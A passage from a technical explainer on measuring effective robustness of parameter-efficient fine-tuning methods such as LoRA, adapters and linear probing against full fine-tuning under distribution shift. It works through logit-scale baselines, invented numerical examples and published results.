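If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the line, the equation for τ explains these numbers. Adversarial training lowered ID accuracy, which reduced predicted OOD accuracy by about 12.8 points, and the models' actual OOD accuracy was only 4.3 points above this lower prediction. They were more consistent across frames than their ID accuracy would suggest, but the ordinary network still classified more of the shifted examples correctly.

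Some interventions produce positive values of both ρ and τ. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model with a modified architecture had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7 points. But across the natural shifts in the main study, few models had positive values of both, and none had large values of both.

Researchers also use ρ to rule out explanations. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rejects training set size as the explanation for CLIP's high ρ on several ImageNet shifts, because training on a random subset of the same data changes accuracy but not ρ. Comparing ρ can similarly test whether underfitting explains LoRA's smaller accuracy drop.

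### A worked example

Suppose a baseline has w = 0.4 and b = 0, so the OOD odds are the ID odds raised to the power 0.4. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the line is much flatter than the one for ImageNetV2.

Full fine-tuning reaches 90.0% ID accuracy, which is odds of 9 to 1. The baseline predicts OOD odds of 9^0.4 ≈ 2.41, or an accuracy of 2.41/3.41 ≈ 70.7%. A LoRA run reaches 80.0%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and 4^0.4 ≈ 1.74 gives a prediction of 63.5%. Suppose the first two runs score exactly what the baseline predicts and a second LoRA run does somewhat better on the shifted data. (The retention ratios use unrounded predictions.)

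| Run | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | ρ (points) | Accuracy gap (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0 | 19.3 | 0.785 |
| LoRA, first run | 80.0% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 0 | 16.5 | 0.794 |
| LoRA, second run | 80.0% | 66.0% | 63.5% | +2.5 | 14.0 | 0.825 |

The first LoRA run has the same ρ as full fine-tuning. It looks more robust on the accuracy gap and the retention ratio, but an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy would have had the same smaller drop. The second run has a real advantage over the baseline. That advantage is 5.3 points when measured by the accuracy gap, but 2.8 of those points come from the run's lower ID accuracy.

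The second run still fails the other test because its τ relative to full fine-tuning is 66.0 − 70.7 = −4.7 points. Full fine-tuning would therefore be the better choice for accuracy on this shifted data, unless LoRA could keep its advantage at a higher ID accuracy.

### When less fitting narrows the gap

Rearranging the definition of ρ shows exactly how the other scores depend on ID accuracy:

accuracy gap = [ID − β(ID)] − ρ

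retention ratio = β(ID)/ID + ρ/ID.

The gap is the drop that the baseline predicts at the model's ID accuracy, minus ρ. For example, the baseline predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 for a model with NoisyStudent's ID accuracy. NoisyStudent's actual drop was 7.5 points, and the difference of 1.1 points matches its ρ. If two models have the same ID accuracy, the one with the higher ρ also has the smaller gap and the higher retention ratio. At different ID accuracies, the three measures can rank models differently.

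Whether underfitting makes the gap larger or smaller depends on the local slope of the baseline, β′(x), which is the change in predicted OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy. To find it, start from the straight line on the logit scale:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b.

The derivative of logit(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

β′(x) / (β(1 − β)) = w / (x(1 − x)),

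and therefore

β′(x) = w · β(1 − β) / (x(1 − x)).

For a model on the line, losing one point of ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy by about β′ points. If β′ is below 1, OOD accuracy falls more slowly than ID accuracy and the gap narrows. If β′ is above 1, the gap widens. The slope varies with x even though w is constant. These are its values for the invented baseline:

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Local slope β′ | Predicted gap (points) |
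|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.5% | 0.58 | 16.5 |
| 90% | 70.7% | 0.92 | 19.3 |
| 95% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 18.5 |
| 98% | 82.6% | 2.93 | 15.4 |

The predicted gap is widest at an ID accuracy of about 91%, where the slope reaches 1. Below that accuracy, underfitting makes a method look more robust, as it did for the first LoRA run. Above it, the bias reverses. For example, if full fine-tuning reached 98% ID accuracy and LoRA reached 95%, both with ρ = 0, LoRA's gap would be about three points wider. Differences in ID accuracy can therefore make PEFT look either more or less robust than full fine-tuning, even on the same shift.

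The retention ratio, β/x, has a different turning point. It rises with ID accuracy when β′ is greater than β/x, which for this baseline happens above about 87%. Between 87% and 91%, a slightly underfitted model therefore looks more robust by the gap but less robust by the retention ratio, even though its ρ is zero.

The slope of a real baseline can be above or below 1. For the rough ImageNetV2 line through AlexNet and PNASNet, β′ is 0.91 at AlexNet's ID accuracy and 1.29 at PNASNet's, and it passes 1 at an ID accuracy of about 65%. Most modern ImageNet models are above 65%, so an underfitted model would usually have a wider gap on ImageNetV2 and look less robust. The effect is stronger on CIFAR-10.1. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a gap of 2.9 points, while a classifier on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, a gap of 12.5 points. Judging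 a PEFT method by its gap on CIFAR-10.1 would therefore penalize it for underfitting.

Question answering has examples of both. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 SQuAD models on four new test sets. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with reference answers, and fitted straight lines to the raw scores:

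| New test set | Slope | Change in the gap if the SQuAD score is 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.4 points narrower |
| New York Times articles | 1.02 | 0.1 points wider |
| Reddit posts | 1.19 | 1.0 point wider |
| Amazon reviews | 1.36 | 1.8 points wider |

The last column follows from the slopes. Underfitting would make a fine-tuning method look very slightly more robust on new Wikipedia articles and noticeably less robust on Amazon reviews.

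ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. For stronger models, Taori and colleagues found that each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. In this range, a PEFT run that ended one point below full fine-tuning on ImageNet could be expected to have a gap between its ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy about seven points wider, without being any less robust. A single logit line can't fit this bend, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above the ResNet-50's accuracy.

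### Comparing two methods without fitting a line

Many papers on PEFT give ID and OOD accuracies for each method but not enough other models to fit a baseline. Their tables can still be informative. Subtracting one model's ρ from another's gives

ρ(A) − ρ(B) = [OOD(A) − OOD(B)] − [β(ID(A)) − β(ID(B))].

Suppose A has lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy than B. The first bracket is positive, and the second is negative for any baseline that rises with ID accuracy. Subtracting the second bracket therefore adds to the first, so A's ρ exceeds B's by more than the raw difference in OOD accuracy.

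Prefix tuning with the medium-sized GPT-2 fits this pattern in Li and Liang's table-to-text experiment. The same reasoning applies to BLEU scores, so prefix tuning would have higher effective robustness than full fine-tuning under any increasing baseline.

If model A is less accurate than model B on both test sets, A has the higher ρ only if the average slope of β between their ID accuracies is greater than the difference in OOD accuracy divided by the difference in ID accuracy. In the example Taori and colleagues used to introduce the problem, A is one point worse than B on the OOD test set and ten points worse on the ID test set, so the slope must be greater than 1/10. Almost any realistic baseline is steeper than that, which supports their inclination to call A more robust.

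Thresholds for real fine-tuning methods are often less clear-cut. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, adapted a model that combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. They tested it on questions about images, using two datasets called VQAv2 and GQA, after corrupting either the images or the text of the questions. They rank methods by the retention ratio, which they call relative robustness (it is not the τ defined above). Multiplying each ratio by the method's ID accuracy recovers its average OOD accuracy. The differences below are PEFT minus full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for versions that share one set of PEFT weights across tasks:

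| Method and test | Retention ratio, PEFT vs. full | ID difference | OOD difference | PEFT has the higher ρ if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, VQAv2, corrupted text | 77.6% vs. 73.7% | −1.4 | +1.6 | β is increasing |
| Adapter, VQAv2, corrupted images | 85.8% vs. 84.9% | −1.4 | −0.6 | Average slope is above 0.43 |
| LoRA, VQAv2, corrupted images | 84.8% vs. 84.9% | −1.4 | −1.2 | Average slope is above 0.89 |
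| Adapter, GQA, corrupted images | 82.5% vs. 89.2% | −0.9 | −4.4 | Average slope is above 4.9 |

The adapter's advantage on corrupted text doesn't depend on the baseline. On corrupted VQAv2 images the adapter probably has the higher ρ too, since a baseline slope of 0.43 would be unusually shallow, but its lead over full fine-tuning could be very small. Either LoRA or full fine-tuning could have the higher ρ, although full fine-tuning has a slightly higher retention ratio. On GQA, full fine-tuning very likely has a higher ρ than the adapter. For the adapter to match it, the baseline would have to fall by almost five points for each point of ID accuracy lost, and of the real baselines described above, only the one for ImageNet-A is that steep. These results are averages over many kinds of corruption, and they also need confidence intervals because differences of about a point may be within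 the noise.

If the baseline β is too high or too low by the same amount everywhere, both values of ρ change equally and ρ(A) − ρ(B) stays the same. An error in the slope does affect the difference, and the effect grows with the gap between the two ID accuracies. In the worked example, a line with w = 0.5 and b = −0.22 still predicts 70.7% for full fine-tuning, but it predicts only 61.6% at 80% ID accuracy, which would give the first LoRA run a ρ of +1.9 instead of zero. When the two ID accuracies are equal, β cancels out and the difference in ρ is the difference in OOD accuracy.

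Even a correct baseline doesn't show whether the stopping-point hypothesis is true, because it describes other models, not how this full fine-tuning run progressed. In the worked example, full fine-tuning might have matched the second LoRA run's ρ of +2.5 when it reached 80.0% ID accuracy, then lost that advantage as training continued.

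## How effective robustness changes during fine-tuning

Pretrained models can gain effective robustness early in fine-tuning and lose most of it by the end. Andreassen and colleagues found this by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data, whereas most studies test only the finished model. The ρ of a PEFT run may therefore depend on how far fine-tuning had progressed as well as on the method.

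### The rise and fall of ρ

The researchers took six standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide version of ResNet-50, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets of several sizes, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The BiT models had been pretrained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. The shifted test data were CIFAR-10.1 for CIFAR-10, and ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet for ImageNet.

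In the pretrained models, ρ started near zero, rose to a peak and then declined. ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising during the decline, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts for the same gain in ID accuracy. Randomly initialized networks with the same architectures had no significant ρ at any point.

The starting value is low because each model began with a new, random final layer and was therefore guessing. At 10% ID accuracy, the CIFAR-10.1 baseline predicts 9.1%, so a guessing model has a ρ of only 0.9 points.

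By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest BiT model had a ρ of about one point on ImageNetV2, which is no larger than the scatter among ordinary models. The model still had a positive ρ on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Andreassen and colleagues say they do not know why these two test sets differ from ImageNetV2.

The model's individual answers changed too. At its peak ρ, it correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every standard model got wrong, about 10% of them. It also had an unusually high dominance probability, meaning its mistakes often differed from those of the standard models. By the end of training, its dominance probability was close to that of standard models. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the line.

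Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned CLIP-type models on bird photographs and tested how well the models matched descriptions to bird species from another dataset. In one run this ability peaked at around epoch 20, but the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the training species came at epoch 60. Choosing a checkpoint by ID accuracy can therefore miss an earlier peak in transfer.

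### Freezing the features did not prevent the decline

In the BiT experiments, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the final layer, so the pretrained features never changed. On ImageNetV2, ρ still fell almost to zero. The loss must have come from how the final layer used the features rather than from damage to the features themselves.

The team compared last-layer training with full fine-tuning on the six smaller networks. Both produced about the same ρ on CIFAR-10.1, and differed mainly in that last-layer training ended at a lower ID accuracy. If two methods follow the same path and one stops sooner, that method can finish with a higher ρ without preserving anything extra.

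Kumar and colleagues found an advantage for linear probing mainly on large shifts, not on small ones such as CIFAR-10.1, so the two studies are compatible. Neither study establishes how effective robustness changes with LoRA or adapters.

Optimization details mattered little. Learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave similar curves on CIFAR-10, and so did two loss functions on ImageNet.

### Larger models and broader pretraining raise the peak

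Larger models generally reached a higher peak, as did models pretrained on larger and more diverse data. When the team varied the share of JFT used in pretraining, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose until the share reached 32 million images and then leveled off. They suspect that the fixed number of pretraining steps caused the plateau. The smallest BiT model was an exception to the general trend, since it had its highest peak with the smallest pretraining dataset.

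Some models pretrained on the large ImageNet were trained again on the narrower 1,000-class version before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Their peak ρ was about one point lower than that of models that skipped this step.

The choice of fine-tuning data also affected ρ. Andreassen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The hardest images gave the highest ρ but a lower final ID accuracy than the random ones. This happened even without pretraining, an exception to the rule that models trained from scratch stay on the line. The hard images may resemble CIFAR-10.1 more closely, or they may be more varied.

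A fair comparison of PEFT with full fine-tuning should therefore use the same starting checkpoint and training examples for both. Otherwise a difference in ρ could come from the data.

### Remembering the old task is not enough

The team then tried to keep ρ high at high ID accuracy. They began with a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into fine-tuning so that the model doesn't forget them. During fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without the buffer and to 63% with it, but the buffer didn't improve the model's ρ on CIFAR-10.1.

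LoRA's tendency to forget less than full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust on shifted data.

Other attempts also failed:

- The team kept the pretrained final layer by matching each CIFAR-10 class to ImageNet classes. This made no significant difference to ρ at the end of fine-tuning.
- They penalized changes to the weights of that layer. A weak penalty slightly lowered ID accuracy without raising ρ, and a strong one prevented the model from reaching high ID accuracy at all.
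- They gradually removed the easy training images until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 were left. This had no apparent effect. Switching a well-trained model to hard images did raise ρ, but ID accuracy fell.

Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights, a method from other researchers, has worked better.

### Part of the peak comes from the measure

A model that loses no accuracy under the shift has a ρ of x − β(x), where x is its ID accuracy. This is effectively a ceiling on ρ, and it changes as the model trains. The table shows the ceiling for CIFAR-10.1, calculated from the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted (w = 0.83, b = −0.47). The last column gives the ρ of a model that avoids half of the predicted drop.

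| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | ρ with no drop (points) | ρ with half the drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 57.7% | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 66.4% | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 79.5% | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 87.8% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 98% | 94.1% | 3.9 | 2.0 |

If a model always avoided half the drop, its ρ would still rise and then fall. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also plotted ρ as a share of the ceiling. The peak no longer appeared in the same place, and the share mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. The scale therefore explains at least part of the early rise in ρ, but not the later loss.

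The ceiling gives a less-trained method another advantage. If LoRA finished at 90% accuracy and full fine-tuning at 95%, and both avoided half the predicted drop, LoRA's ρ would be 1.7 points higher.

### Where fully fine-tuned models end up

Miller and colleagues tested several distribution shifts, comparing fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet improved both ID and OOD accuracy, but on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as the models trained from scratch, so their effective robustness ρ was about zero.

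On CIFAR-10.2, the team also tested ImageNet models zero-shot, restricting their predictions to classes that match those of CIFAR-10. These models were above the line, so ImageNet pretraining had given them some effective robustness on this shift, but it was gone after fine-tuning.

On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam-WILDS, however, the fine-tuned models followed a separate line from the models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models learn from ImageNet to recognize objects from many viewpoints, which helps with photographs from new cameras. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so this skill would be less useful for them.

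In the wildlife results, fine-tuned models with positive weight decay tended to lie above the trend for those with none, but the models with the best ID and OOD scores used no weight decay. Weight decay can therefore change the ρ of full fine-tuning on some shifts. If a study used different weight decay for LoRA and full fine-tuning, a difference in ρ between them could come from weight decay rather than from LoRA.

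### Which shifts pretraining helps with

A fine-tuning method can preserve robustness only if pretraining provided it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* argues that pretraining helps models extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, but that it does not correct biases in that data.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, every test input could plausibly have come from the source distribution, and only the frequencies change. For example, most cats in the training photographs might be indoors and most cats in the test photographs outdoors. In an out-of-support shift, some test inputs are of a kind absent from the source distribution, such as night photographs for a model trained only on daytime ones.

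A theorem about logistic regression motivates the argument. With inputs x, labels y = ±1 and weights w, the training loss is

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)),

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + exp(y wᵀx)).

Every term in the gradient is a multiple of a training input. Suppose the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, because some kinds of variation never occur in them. Gradient descent then changes w only within W and leaves the rest of the starting weights alone. If the loss has a minimum, training with a suitable learning rate converges to

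ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀.

Here w* depends only on the training data, w₀ is the vector of starting weights, and P⊥ keeps the part of w₀ perpendicular to W. The second term adds nothing to ŵᵀx when the test input x lies inside W, so pretraining can change the prediction only when x lies at least partly outside W.

The theorem describes converged training, but a run that stops early keeps part of its starting weights in W, so pretraining can affect its predictions even under an in-support shift. The theorem also can't show whether PEFT preserves more than full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning never erases the useful part of w₀ in this linear model. In a deep network, however, fine-tuning can change the features.

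Experiments on altered ImageNet images support the distinction. For one in-support shift, the researchers gave training images color tints that were partly tied to their class and gave test images random tints. For the other, they reversed which classes were common between training and testing. For the out-of-support shifts, they tinted or vertically flipped only the test images. After full fine-tuning, CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer had a ρ close to zero on the in-support shifts but a substantial ρ on the out-of-support shifts.

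Natural shifts gave broadly similar results. Among 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models, the highest ρ on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images. Some of these models had a substantial ρ on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers then used a classifier to separate sketches and renditions that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that could not. The models' average ρ was much higher on the images that looked unlike ImageNet, even after adjusting for difficulty. But only 162 sketches could pass for photographs, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

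This may explain why the BiT model in the study by Andreassen and colleagues kept some ρ on ImageNet-R but almost none on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R includes paintings and toys, which are unlike most ImageNet photographs, whereas ImageNetV2 contains more photographs of the same kind.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* also provides direct evidence that less training can produce a higher ρ. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP from a zero-shot classifier with a range of settings. Low learning rates and short training left a substantial ρ even on the shift with class-related tints, but generally gave lower accuracy on both the source and the shifted data. The settings with the best ID accuracy left little ρ.

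A positive ρ for a PEFT method on a shift like ImageNetV2 may therefore just mean that training stopped early. On sketches there is more lasting robustness to preserve, so a real difference between methods is more plausible. But preserving more of the pretrained model isn't always good. The paper cites a model that kept a sensitivity to tennis balls from ImageNet after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where tennis balls are irrelevant. A method that changes the model less might also keep more of these irrelevant sensitivities.

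### Full fine-tuning as the baseline

Researchers can separate the effect of PEFT from the effect of stopping early by using the full fine-tuning curve, but not by using the usual baseline line, which is fitted to models trained from scratch. To trace the curve, they fully fine-tune the same pretrained model and record pairs of ID and OOD accuracy as they vary the training length, learning rate or amount of data.

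Let F(x) be the OOD accuracy on this curve at ID accuracy x. For a PEFT run P with ID accuracy x,

ρ(P) = [OOD(P) − F(x)] + [F(x) − β(x)].

The first bracket is what PEFT adds beyond full fine-tuning at the same ID accuracy. The second is the ρ that full fine-tuning has at that point. Here is an invented example:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Prediction of the scratch line | ρ (points) |
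|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, final | 80% | 70.5% | 65% | 5.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, stopped early | 80% | 70% | 65% | 5.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, final | 90% | 78% | 78% | 0 |

At 80% ID accuracy, LoRA has 0.5 points more effective robustness than full fine-tuning. The gap between the final models is 5.5 points because full fine-tuning loses 5.0 points after it passes 80%. The 0.5-point difference could easily be noise, since the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about one point on a test set of 2,000 images, although testing both models on the same images usually makes the estimate of their difference more precise. The final fully fine-tuned model is also 7.5 points more accurate than LoRA on the shifted data.

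LoRA's own contribution doesn't depend on the line for models trained from scratch, but that line still helps check whether pretraining provided any robustness.

Effective robustness depends on the amount of training data as well as training length. In question answering, for example, it falls as models train on more examples. The weight-decay results on wildlife photographs suggest that varying different settings can trace slightly different curves. A single early checkpoint may therefore understate how robust full fine-tuning can be at that ID accuracy.

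In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested a vision transformer during fine-tuning with seven methods, including full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and BitFit. They trained it on one domain of DomainNet, which covers six visual domains, and tested it on the others. OOD accuracy closely tracked ID accuracy, with no trade-off between the two. We would expect this if the methods followed similar paths, but Li and colleagues did not calculate ρ, so they could have missed smaller differences.

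By contrast, accuracy on Caltech-256 images (everyday objects) with small adversarial changes rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%. The decline was slightly more gradual for LoRA and adapters. Accuracy itself fell here, whereas in the experiments of Andreassen and colleagues only the advantage over the baseline fell.

### How stopping times can create a gap

Ponnock's *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) shows how strongly stopping times can affect a comparison. The study compares full fine-tuning with attention distillation, which trains a network from random weights to copy a pretrained network's attention maps. These maps record how much each part of an image draws on every other part. The two methods often ended at different ID accuracies, so the comparison has the same problem even though distillation isn't a form of PEFT.

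Ponnock trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes, with three random seeds per method. The score was the retention ratio, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. (Ponnock calls this ratio effective robustness.) Training stopped when validation accuracy seemed to have leveled off, which cut some distilled runs far short of their planned 300 epochs. Ponnock later reran them to the end. The gaps below are fine-tuning minus distillation, in percentage points of the retention ratio:

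| Distilled run stopped at | Gap at the stopping point | Gap after the full schedule | Gap at a matched, lower ID accuracy | Gap at the highest matched ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 145 | 5.8 | 0.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Epoch 220 | 3.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Epoch 290 | 1.8 | 1.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Fine-tuning looked clearly better at the stopping points, but most of its lead disappeared when the distilled runs finished. At matched ID accuracy, which method was ahead varied between seeds. One matched comparison would not have been enough, because at about 82.5% ID accuracy the retention ratios of the three distilled runs ranged from 43.7% to 48.0%.

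The choice of measure also reversed one of the trends. Across 15 distilled runs, some with an added penalty on their attention maps, the retention ratio rose with the stopping epoch (correlation +0.98). When Ponnock used the distance from a fitted probit line, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models were used to fit the line. By that measure, distillation was ahead of fine-tuning at the stopping point for two of the three seeds.

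The ImageNet-Sketch results help explain the reversal. Finishing the schedule raised one distilled run from 82.5% to 88.5% ID accuracy and from 32.7% to 39.4% sketch accuracy, a gain of about 1.1 points on sketches per point of ID accuracy. Its retention ratio rose from 40% to 44%. But one of the baselines combined models trained from scratch with fine-tuned ones. Between a scratch run at 85.0% ID accuracy and a fine-tuned run at 89.2%, sketch accuracy rises from 27.2% to 39.3%, or nearly three points per point of ID accuracy. The distilled run improved more slowly than this, so its effective robustness relative to that baseline fell.

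Much of that steep slope probably reflects the benefit of pretraining, since only the fine-tuned runs started from pretrained weights. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that longer distillation reduces effective robustness. Ponnock also cautions that the 24 available models cover too narrow a range of ID accuracy to determine the baseline well.

Matching ID accuracy did not control for differences in the learning-rate schedule. Two fine-tuned models from the same seed had ID accuracies of 87.1% and 87.2%, but their retention ratios differed by 2.0 points. The model with the higher ratio was partway through a long schedule of falling learning rates, while the other had completed a shorter schedule. A full fine-tuning curve built from intermediate checkpoints could therefore differ from one built from shorter, completed runs by more than the effect a PEFT study is trying to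 measure.

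## Image models: parameter-efficient methods, linear probes and full fine-tuning compared

Kumar and colleagues make the best argument that freezing weights makes an image model more robust. Their linear probes had higher average OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning, which they explain by what they call feature distortion. They prove in a simplified model that this distortion can make full fine-tuning do worse than a linear probe on shifted data throughout training.

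### How full fine-tuning can distort features

The simplified model has two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into k features, and a final layer v, the head, turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Pretraining supplies the starting features B₀, but the head is new and starts at zero or at random values. If the training inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the right answers are Y, the training loss is

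L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖².

Linear probing changes only v. Full fine-tuning also changes B, using the gradient

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Every row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0 and a gradient step leaves Bu unchanged. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data span, while fitting a single head to the changed features. A shifted input may lie partly in the unchanged directions, where that head no longer suits the features.

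In an invented example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained model has a single feature, x₁ + x₂, which is ideal because doubling it gives the right answer. In the source data, x₂ is always zero.

A linear probe learns to double the feature, so it is correct on both source and shifted data. Full fine-tuning changes both the head v, which starts at 0, and the feature's weight b on x₁, which starts at 1. With very small training steps, v² and b² grow at the same rate, so v² − b² stays at −1. Training ends when vb = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60. The model then predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the source data but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

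Stopping early makes this worse, because the head v grows steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the coefficient on x₂ grows with it. That coefficient would be right only if v reached 2, but b would then be √5 ≈ 2.24, and the model would predict 4.47x₁ on the source data instead of 2x₁. The general proof also relies on the head and the features changing together, which leaves at least one group of inputs with the wrong answers.

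Full fine-tuning kept the useful part of the starting weights in the single-layer logistic regression described earlier. Here it also keeps the pretrained weight on x₂, but the head no longer multiplies that weight by the right amount.

### When the theorem applies

Kumar and colleagues turn this reasoning into a lower bound on the OOD error of full fine-tuning, which holds at every time t:

√L_OOD(t) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

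Here L_OOD is the mean squared error on shifted data, and w* contains the ideal weights of the whole model. The other symbols correspond to the conditions for distortion:

- σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. It is positive only if they vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
- θ is an angle between the pretrained features and the missing directions. Its cosine is zero if some combination of the features doesn't respond to those directions at all.
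- φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal head. It is usually large for a random head.
- ε measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal ones that work on both source and shifted data.

If ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is uninformative, so the result is useful only for good pretrained features and large shifts. Under similar conditions, the probe's OOD error becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's as the features approach the ideal. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower ID error because it can adjust them to the training data.

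The theorem doesn't cover PEFT methods, most of which change the features while a new head is still being trained. In the example above, even a rank-one LoRA correction could alter the feature as much as full fine-tuning does. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit from leaving features unchanged, but it doesn't establish that LoRA or adapters provide that benefit.

### Linear probing on ten shifts

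The experiments used ResNet-50 models with several kinds of pretraining, and a CLIP vision transformer for the ImageNet shifts. In Living-17, models classify images into 17 kinds of animal, and a model might train on black bears and be tested on polar bears. Entity-30 has the same design with 30 broader categories. The DomainNet models trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The FMoW models trained on satellite images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe.

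Many of these comparisons need no fitted line, because lower ID accuracy with higher OOD accuracy means a higher ρ under any increasing baseline (the sign rule). The differences below are linear probing minus full fine-tuning, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in the paper:

| Shift | ID difference | OOD difference | Linear probing has the higher ρ if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | −5.5 | +2.7 | β is increasing |
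| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | −5.5 | −9.6 | Average slope is above 1.7 |
| Entity-30 | −3.0 | +2.5 | β is increasing |
| Living-17 | −0.6 | +4.4 | β is increasing |
| DomainNet | +4.9 | +24.2 | Average slope is below 4.9 |
| FMoW | −7.4 | +4.6 | β is increasing |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | Average slope is above 0.9 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | −2.0 | +18.2 | β is increasing |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | −2.0 | +5.9 | β is increasing |
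| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | −2.0 | +17.9 | β is increasing |

The sign rule is enough to decide seven of the ten comparisons in favor of linear probing. On DomainNet, the probe was better on both test sets, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. The baseline is unlikely to be steep enough to explain the probe's lead.

Comparing the methods on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 requires a fitted line. The CIFAR-10.1 line from Andreassen and colleagues predicts 92.5% OOD accuracy for the fully fine-tuned model and 82.3% for the probe. They scored 92.3% and 82.7%, so both are on the line to within sampling error, which agrees with the earlier finding for last-layer training on this shift. On ImageNetV2, the rough line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts that the probe will be 2.5 points worse. It was 1.8 points worse, and the 0.7-point difference from the prediction is within the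 normal scatter.

Linear probing has a clear advantage in effective robustness on the large shifts and little or none on the small ones, as the theory predicts.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the stopping-point hypothesis by choosing each method's learning rate and stopping point according to OOD test accuracy. This is impossible in practice, but it shows how well full fine-tuning could have done with perfect stopping. Full fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%, while linear probing reached 67.1%.

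The result also depended on the quality of the features. On Living-17, with an older pretrained model that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat the probe both ID (96% to 92%) and OOD (71% to 66%).

### Probing first, then fine-tuning everything

If a bad starting head causes the distortion, a better one should reduce it. In the invented example, fine-tuning from the probe's head of v = 2 changes nothing, because the error is already zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes all the weights, starting from the probe's head.

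| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning from a new head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On ImageNet, LP-FT and ordinary full fine-tuning used the same amount of computation and both reached 81.7% ID accuracy, so they have the same baseline. The published averages imply that LP-FT scored about 60.6% across the four shifts, compared with 48.1% for full fine-tuning. Its ρ was therefore about 12.5 points higher on average.

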